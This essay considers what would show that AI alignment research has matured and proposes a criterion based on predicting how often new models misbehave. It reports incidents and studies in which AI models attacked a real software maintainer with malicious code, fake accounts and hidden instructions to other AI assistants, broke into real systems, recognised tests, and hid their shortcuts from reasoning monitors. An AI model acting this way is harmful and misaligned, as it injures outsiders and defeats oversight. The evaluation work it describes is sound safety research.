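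By this measure alignment is very young. In Silva's count, 85 percent of safety papers appeared in 2024 and 2025. In 2024 Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and the training of new researchers. It committed $351 million in 2025 and expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026, which would be about two-thirds of the three-year total.

A forecaster has to decide whether the thousandth paper counts as much as the tenth. Davidson counted percentage increases because he didn't know even roughly how much effort AGI would take. If a problem might need a thousand papers or a million, going from 100 to 200 is as likely to solve it as going from 10,000 to 20,000. Silva's running total rose from 34 papers at the end of 2020 to 320 three years later and 2,182 two years after that. That is about 418 successive increases of 1 percent, 46 percent of which came in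 the last two years. Those two years are 40 percent of the period, so counting percentage increases gives them only slightly more weight than counting years does. The two methods give the same weights when effort grows at a steady percentage rate.

The argument about serial time is that some work also has to happen in order. Suppose a research programme needs 100 person-years of work that people can divide among themselves, plus five years of steps that must follow one another. Ten people would finish in 15 years, a hundred in 6 and a thousand in 5.1, because adding people doesn't shorten the five years of sequential steps.

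Coefficient Giving argues that money received now is worth more than money received in two years, because organisations need time to hire, expand and make plans. Much of the billion dollars committed in 2026 will pay for research done later.

Davidson tried a model in which researchers had to reach several goals in sequence. This lowered the estimated chance of AGI in the first decades but hardly changed the forecast for 2036, because he made no assumption about how many of the goals researchers had already reached by 2020. Alignment forecasters have the same difficulty, since knowing that the work has stages doesn't help much unless they also know which stage it has reached.

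Research effort is harder to measure by counting people now that AI systems do some of the work. In Silva's study, two AI models read the titles and abstracts of 69,290 papers and sorted them by subject, and a third model from a different developer checked samples of the results. At one minute per abstract, one person would have needed about 1,155 hours, or 29 working weeks, and a count of the authors' hours would leave out most of this reading. People wrote the definitions, and one of them settled 131 disagreements between the models, siding with the study's original label in 73 percent of cases.

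The project suggests that the easiest work to hand over to AI systems is work that people could have divided among themselves, such as reading abstracts, though one project can't show what share of alignment research AI systems do. If AI systems added the equivalent of 900 workers to the team of a hundred in the example above, the programme would take 5.1 years instead of 6. To save much more time, they would have to shorten the steps that come one after another, perhaps by designing and running each experiment faster.

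## What would count as maturity for alignment

Alignment researchers now have money and colleagues, but a company deciding whether to release a powerful AI system needs to know whether their methods work. There is no generally accepted test for that. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, points out that Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, had no goal for alignment in the roadmap where it publishes some of its highest safety priorities. Five criteria are worth considering:

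- a research framework that alignment researchers share
- alignment training in products with more than a billion users
- clean results on tests of behaviour
- a safety case, which is a structured argument, open to outside review, that a system is safe for a stated use
- accurate predictions of how new models will behave

### A shared research framework

Researchers with a shared framework can build on one another's results because they agree on what counts as a problem and as a solution. Agreement also helps governments. The blog Planned Obsolescence argues that society has good reason to treat speculative claims differently from established ones, even though some speculation turns out to be right. Svante Arrhenius estimated in 1896 how much human carbon dioxide emissions would warm the Earth, and scientists took about eighty more years to reach even a rough consensus. If alignment researchers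 agreed on the basics, lawmakers could base technical standards on something firmer than individual forecasts.

But scientists can agree on something false. *How long would it take to solve the ASI alignment problem?* gives the example of astronomers, who by 500 CE had settled on the theory that the Sun goes around the Earth. Most kept to it until Galileo saw moons circling Jupiter in 1610. Dating the maturity of astronomy by its shared framework would therefore put it about 1,100 years too early.

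Those astronomers could still predict eclipses fairly well, so a false framework can be good enough for a stated purpose. It becomes dangerous when people apply it to something new, and alignment researchers want to apply theirs to AI systems more capable than any they have studied.

### Training used by more than a billion people

More than a billion people use AI products, and the companies behind the main chatbots use alignment training to shape how those chatbots behave. With so many users, even rare failures can happen often. If a billion people each asked one question a day and one answer in a million went seriously wrong, there would be a thousand bad answers a day, and newspapers would report some of them.

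But users can report only the failures they notice, and doctors gave lidocaine for 25 years without noticing that they had no evidence for it. Most of this experience also comes from people asking questions, and a model can behave quite differently when it works alone on a long task.

In July 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave Anthropic's model Mythos 5 a hacking exercise, which was to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) explains that the testers had deliberately left internet access on, and that the model ran without the safeguards against hacking that Anthropic adds to its general releases. In 9 of the 43 runs, Mythos 5 went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations.

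In the worst case, the AI submitted malicious code to a real software project, made fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept the code, and tried to trick other AI coding assistants with hidden instructions. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) replayed the attack with simulated tools to find out what would have stopped it. During a long task, a model periodically summarises its work and continues from the summary. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack and added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise.

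After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered, when asked directly, that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. When it carried on with the task instead, it attacked in every sample, even with all 16 additions. With an added section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that alignment training may carry over less well to long, difficult tasks than to direct questions. If they are right, a billion satisfied users are good evidence about chatbots but weak evidence about AI systems that work unsupervised.

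### Clean results on behavioural tests

Researchers can test a model before its release, and in a simulation they can give it opportunities to misbehave that would be too dangerous in real life. Some results are encouraging. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, by Souly, Kirk and colleagues, tested four leading models as coding assistants inside an AI laboratory and found no confirmed case of a model sabotaging safety research.

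After the July incident, Järviniemi and colleagues built a larger test from 100 invented hacking exercises and ran eight models on it. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise and, when it did not, the main reason that appeared in its written reasoning.

| Model | Developer | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for not doing so |
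|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | Anthropic | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
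| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 0% | Practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 both have a clean result, but for different reasons. GPT-5.5 mostly stopped because of obstacles, such as a website that wouldn't let it open an account. OpenAI's next two models in the table, which were more capable, attacked in 7 and 32 percent of runs. A clean result may therefore simply mean that a model isn't yet able to do the harm.

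Järviniemi and colleagues can't tell whether the newer Anthropic models are better aligned or better at recognising a test. Opus 5.5 mostly reasoned that an attack was out of scope, which looks better, but the newer models also suspected much more often that somebody was testing their alignment. Mythos 5 raised that possibility in only 2 percent of its runs.

XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes this as a disagreement in which AISI points to awareness of tests and Anthropic points to better training. Both could be partly right. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), which covers four earlier incidents, reports that biased reasoning had declined across the company's released models. Anthropic suspected that changes to its training were responsible.

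Models' awareness of tests seems to be increasing. Anthropic's researchers use interpretability tools to look for internal signs that a model is treating a situation as a test and that this is influencing its behaviour. They found such signs in 43 percent of the audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 32 to 36 percent for three earlier models. The LessWrong user cheema (2026), who collected these results in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that Anthropic hasn't reported how much the awareness changed behaviour, or in which direction.

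A test can also make a model look worse than it is. In 89 percent of its runs, GPT-6 Astra's reasoning included a correct statement that its tool results were fabricated. It might have behaved differently if it had believed a real person would suffer. Its attacks still broke the rules of the exercise, and Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when the model believes it is in a simulation.

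Researchers learn much of this by reading what models write while they reason, which works only if the models keep writing their reasoning down. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for shortcuts (getting a good score without doing the task properly) was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning.

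Cheng quotes the details from Google's full safety report. The run was small and separate from any released model. During training, features associated with shortcuts became 26 percent more common in the model's solutions, while the words it used to discuss shortcuts became 61 percent rarer. The share of its shortcuts that it did not mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent. In a comparable run where the training process had no access to the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, so the penalty probably caused the drop in mentions.

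Suppose the 26 percent increase applies to the number of shortcuts, so that 100 at the start became 126 by the end. The shortcuts the model didn't mention then rose from 11 to 46, while those it mentioned fell from 89 to 80. Someone who counted only the shortcuts the model mentioned would have reported a 10 percent improvement.

Even a test that no model recognises as a test supports only a limited claim. If the 100 exercises count as independent trials, a model that attacks in none of them could still have a true attack rate of up to about 3 percent, by the rule of three at 95 percent confidence. The exercises also cover only hacking.

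### A safety case

A safety case explains why the evidence about a system is enough. It can combine several kinds of evidence, such as test results, monitoring and limits on what the system can reach. A 2024 post listed in UK AISI's *Updates on AISI's work* defines a safety case as covering only one specific setting in which developers train or use the system. Whoever writes one has to state each claim, its support and any assumptions, so an outside reviewer can look for the weakest step.

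The easiest kind of safety case to write rests on the argument that the system can't cause the harm in question. In November 2024 AISI published a template for showing that a system has no offensive hacking capabilities. That argument fails once a system does have them. By 2026 AISI was reporting that the length of the hacking tasks models could complete alone was doubling every few months, and that GPT-5.5 was the second model to finish one of AISI's simulated multi-step attacks.

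A developer who can no longer argue that a model is unable to attack has to argue that the model won't attack or that something will stop it. Showing that it won't attack runs into all the problems with tests again. A monitor might stop it, but Järviniemi and colleagues warn that a model's excuses can mislead a monitor. Mythos 5 often reasoned that the person it was attacking was part of the simulation, for instance because his project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, though many real programmers keep such files. Anthropic says its monitor would probably have missed an earlier incident because similar reasoning made the model's actions look acceptable.

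Safety cases also depend on assumptions that can be false. In the four incidents that Anthropic investigated, Claude models broke into real companies' systems during hacking exercises. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a setup mistake had left them online. A safety case would probably have assumed that the exercises were offline, and a reviewer who checked only its logic would have approved it.

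The safety case has a further weakness as a criterion for the maturity of alignment, because it can succeed without alignment. A badly misaligned model might be safe inside a sealed computer that only checks proofs. A sound safety case for that use would be evidence of good engineering, but very little evidence that anyone can make a model pursue the intended goals. A safety case whose conclusion depended on the model's behaviour would be better evidence of maturity, and writing one would require knowing how often the model misbehaves.

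### Predicting how new models will behave

If researchers understand how training shapes a model, they should be able to predict how the next model will behave before anyone tests it. Correct predictions would be hard to fake, and they would be more useful than tests to a company still deciding whether to train a larger model.

The main objection is that the record so far is poor. Google DeepMind's interpretability researchers studied which stages of training give the Gemini models their safety-related properties. They found that most of these properties came from the initial training on large amounts of data and a stage in which the model learns from example answers, not from later stages such as reinforcement learning, where it learns from rewards. They had expected the opposite, and they warned that the finding might not hold for other models or later versions of Gemini. Anthropic searched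 its training for the source of Mythos 5's biased reasoning and could not identify a single root cause.

The AISI results show how hard it would have been to predict how often new models would attack. One simple method is to assume that each new model will behave like the one before it. Opus 4.8 attacked in 8 percent of runs, so this method would have predicted 8 percent for Mythos 5, which attacked in 60 percent. It would then have predicted 60 percent for the next Anthropic models, which attacked in 1 percent or less. For OpenAI, it would have predicted no attacks by GPT-5.6 Sol, which attacked in 7 percent of runs, and 7 percent for GPT-6 Astra, which attacked in 32 percent. A useful theory of alignment would have to predict behavior much better than this method does.

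### Whether alignment can learn from its failures

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares think that alignment is far from mature and can't mature in the usual way. *Won't there be early warnings researchers can use to identify problems?*, a page on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, compares alignment to alchemy. In the year 1100, alchemists might have offered half a dozen plans for turning lead into gold, and none would have worked, because nobody yet had the necessary knowledge. Having several plans for surviving superintelligence is no comfort if they all come from a field at that stage.

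Yudkowsky and Soares's main example is the submersible *Titan*. Its builder, OceanGate, fitted the hull with sensors meant to give warning before it failed. In July 2022 passengers heard a loud bang, and the sensors recorded a lasting change in the strain on the hull. Nobody at the company treated it as an emergency, and in June 2023 the hull imploded and killed everyone on board. OceanGate had measurements but no theory for judging which readings were dangerous. Yudkowsky and Soares think AI companies are in the same position. Other engineers could at least study the wreck of the *Titan*, while a failure with superhuman AI might leave nobody to learn from it.

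Planned Obsolescence gives the best recent statement of the opposing view, although it is more about agreement on the risks than about solving alignment. Researchers have now seen thousands of public examples of AI agents lying, cheating and working around safeguards, whereas people writing about superintelligence ten or fifteen years ago imagined that it might arrive without warning. Every new model gives researchers more to study, and in the blog's phrase, "The scientific fruit is on the floor". According to the blog, the evidence will probably never be as solid as it is for tobacco and lung cancer, but scientists could still agree in time to support serious technical standards. Because AI is improving so quickly, that agreement might form quickly too.

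The months after the July incident offer evidence for both sides. AISI's researchers recreated the failure many times under controlled conditions and varied one thing after another, which OceanGate never did. The specific fault they found was that the model's excuses always favoured carrying on with the task. Anthropic's later models attacked in at most 1 percent of runs. If better training brought the rate down, the field detected a dangerous behaviour and largely removed it within a few months.

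But Anthropic doesn't know exactly what caused the behaviour, and AISI doesn't know whether it has gone away or become harder to see. OceanGate was in a similar position after the bang. OpenAI's results moved the other way over the same period, so having feedback doesn't guarantee that each generation will improve.

The two sides disagree mainly about whether failures in weak systems resemble the failures that could be fatal in strong ones. If they do, developers can practise on models that can't yet do great damage. If the dangerous behaviour appears only when a system could defeat the people overseeing it, practising on weaker models won't reveal it. Present evidence can't settle this, because no such system exists.

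People who estimate how much of the work is done have usually already taken a side on what would count as maturity. For example, an estimate from early 2026 puts alignment at 10 to 20 percent done. It counts effort in full-time years of safety and alignment research across universities, companies, governments and independent groups, with part-time work counted as a fraction, and adds a share of the work on the theory of how language models learn. Its author based the percentage on their own survey of progress, most of which was made in the last five years.

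That author expects safety to come from many layers of precautions, added one at a time, so it makes sense to speak of a tenth or a fifth of them. Someone who thinks alignment needs one fundamental discovery would reject the percentage, because 10,000 person-years of other work may have brought that discovery no closer. The estimate also doesn't include a test for whether the work is finished, so nobody could use it to say when alignment had matured.

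### Too loose or too strict

Many earlier fields have met loose criteria for maturity such as secure funding, a shared framework or wide adoption, so forecasters can work out how long they took. But more than a billion people already use AI systems that have had alignment training. If wide adoption counts as maturity, the remaining wait is zero years, which wouldn't reassure people who worry about superhuman AI.

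A strict criterion has the opposite problem. Alignment researchers need methods that keep working as AI systems rapidly become more capable and can sometimes tell that they are being tested. Few fields have needed such methods. A steam boiler worked the same way during an inspection as at any other time, and an engineer who understood one boiler could be fairly confident about the next. None of the studies of earlier fields measured the time to a comparable point, so a strict criterion has no base rate.

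It is better to choose a criterion for what meeting it would allow people to do, and then accept whatever evidence exists about how long that will take. Loosening the criterion until there is enough historical data to estimate a time would answer a different question. A looser criterion can still give a minimum time for a stricter one if a field has to meet the looser one first. But the criterion with the best historical data is being self-sustaining, and alignment has probably already met it, so that minimum has passed.

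### A proposed criterion

Yudkowsky and Soares say that experts in a mature field would have theories about exactly what changes as an AI system gets a little smarter, and would compare those theories with observations. Planned Obsolescence says that scientists come to agree partly by seeing whose predictions turn out to be more accurate. The two sides disagree about almost everything else, but both would count successful predictions as progress.

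The following criterion builds on that. It is a proposal, and no organisation has adopted it.

We propose calling alignment mature for a stated use, up to a stated level of capability, when independent teams using published methods can predict how often new models will seriously misbehave. Their predictions must be accurate within a stated error and must have held over several generations of models.

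Each part needs a definition before anyone makes a prediction:

1. *Serious misbehaviour* could mean any action outside the model's instructions that harms, or would have harmed, someone who had not agreed to take part.
2. *Capability level* could be the length of task that the model completes half the time with a fixed computing budget.
3. *A generation* is a model that can complete tasks twice as long as the last one counted, so that a minor update doesn't add an easy success.
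4. *Independent teams* are at least two groups outside the developer, each of which seals its prediction before the model is tested.
5. *Stated error* is a range that should contain the true rate nine times out of ten, with its upper end no more than ten times its lower end. Without that limit, a team could predict "between 0 and 100 percent" and always be right.

The number of generations to require depends on what chance of passing by luck is acceptable. Suppose a team with no real understanding has a 50 percent chance of getting the rate inside its range each time. Its chance of being right at least seven times out of eight is 9/256, or 3.5 percent. A team whose ranges contain the truth nine times out of ten has an 81 percent chance of passing the same test. Requiring eight out of eight would fail more than half of such teams, so it makes sense to allow one miss.

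Requiring eight generations also sets a minimum wait that doesn't depend on other fields. If task length doubles every four months, eight doublings take 32 months. Even if somebody published a perfect method tomorrow, alignment couldn't meet this criterion until the summer of 2029.

Accurate predictions alone wouldn't make a model safe to use. A team that correctly predicted Mythos 5's rate of 60 percent would understand the model well and would advise against releasing it. For alignment to pass the five-part test for reliable practical output, the predicted rate would also have to be low enough for the stated purpose.

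### How the proposal meets the objections

The proposal handles false consensus better than a shared framework does, because passing depends on the teams' predictions being correct, whether or not they agree about theory. But geocentric astronomers would have passed a test based on predicting eclipses, and a false theory of alignment could also pass for as long as new models resembled old ones. One remedy is to require that at least one of the eight generations broke the trend and that the teams predicted the break. In the AISI data, both the rise to 60 percent and the fall afterwards would qualify as breaks.

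Because models can recognise tests, the teams should predict the rate in ordinary use, and the scorers should measure it there. Regulators had a similar problem with Volkswagen's diesel cars, whose software recognised an emissions test and cut pollution only during the test. Researchers exposed the cars by measuring their exhaust on the road. The scorers should also count what a model does instead of what it writes, since the model in Google's training run took shortcuts more often as it mentioned them less.

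However, misbehaviour in ordinary use is difficult to measure, and the result depends heavily on what is counted. The 2026 incidents give three different ratios.

| What happened | Number found | Searched among | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsanctioned actions by Mythos 5 in AISI's exercise | 9 | 43 runs | 1 in 5 |
| Break-ins in Anthropic's first search | 3 | about 141,000 transcripts of hacking exercises with possible internet access | 1 in 47,000 |
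| Break-ins in Anthropic's wider search | 4 | about 481 million transcripts of many kinds | 1 in 120 million |

All three rates are correct, although the first also covers less serious actions. The lowest is low mostly because it includes a huge number of transcripts in which a break-in could hardly have happened. A prediction therefore has to specify the task, the tools and the safeguards as well as the model. Anthropic's four break-ins all happened in exercises built by the same outside partner, so they may count as one failure repeated four times.

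Searchers can miss incidents as well. Anthropic's first search overlooked a set of transcripts that included the fourth break-in. In the wider search, a first scan picked out 9.2 million transcripts for Claude to review, but a model might excuse the same behaviour in another model's work. Reviewers could estimate how much a search misses by hiding staged incidents in the transcripts. If they hid 50 and the search found 45, it would probably find about nine in ten real incidents of the same kind.

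Rare failures are also hard to measure. To estimate a failure rate to within about a factor of two, the scorers need to see roughly ten failures. That takes 10,000 uses if the rate is one in a thousand and 10 million if it is one in a million. A product with a billion users can supply that many, provided the company lets outsiders study those uses and protects its customers' privacy. Counting failures cannot work for a disaster that must never happen even once.

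The teams would instead have to predict the steps that lead to a disaster. Järviniemi and colleagues divided the attack in their test into five stages, from looking into an outside target to delivering malicious code, and a team could predict how many runs would reach each stage. That would help only if disasters develop through stages that a model sometimes reaches without going further.

A prediction can also turn out wrong because a developer acted on it. If a team predicts that a new model will attack in 30 percent of runs, its developer will probably retrain it to attack less often. The teams should therefore say which training methods their prediction assumes, and the scorers should test a copy of the model from before any late changes.

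The proposal doesn't solve the problem of a failure that nobody survives, because every correct prediction in the record would be about a model whose misbehaviour people had survived. If a model begins to behave differently only when it could win a conflict with its overseers, eight correct predictions about weaker models would give no warning. Yudkowsky and Soares could accept everything in the record and still refuse to trust the ninth prediction. A theory that had explained earlier changes in behaviour would be a better reason for trust than a curve that merely fit them, but it would still be applied to a kind of system that nobody had observed. Passing the proposed test would therefore not be sufficient for superhuman AI, although failing it would be a good reason not to build one.

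Capability also keeps increasing while scorers check predictions. If the length of task that models can complete doubles every four months and checking a prediction takes six, the newest models can complete tasks almost three times as long as the models in the latest result could. In another post, AISI reported that letting AI agents use more computing power changes how difficult a task they can solve, so a model could exceed the capability level at which predictions were checked, without new training, if somebody pays for a longer run.

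Developers could deal with the delay by waiting for each result before releasing anything more capable, or they could predict two or three generations ahead and accept larger errors. Waiting is safer but more expensive, and it works only if competitors wait too. Predictions made that far ahead are least reliable where the danger is greatest.

The criterion includes a capability level, so alignment could be mature for models that do a day's work but not for models that do a month's. It could also stop being mature if a new training method made the old predictions fail. A forecaster who needs a single date for maturity could use the first year in which the successful predictions cover the most capable models on sale. By December 2026 no such series of predictions existed, even for the hacking exercises that researchers have studied most closely.
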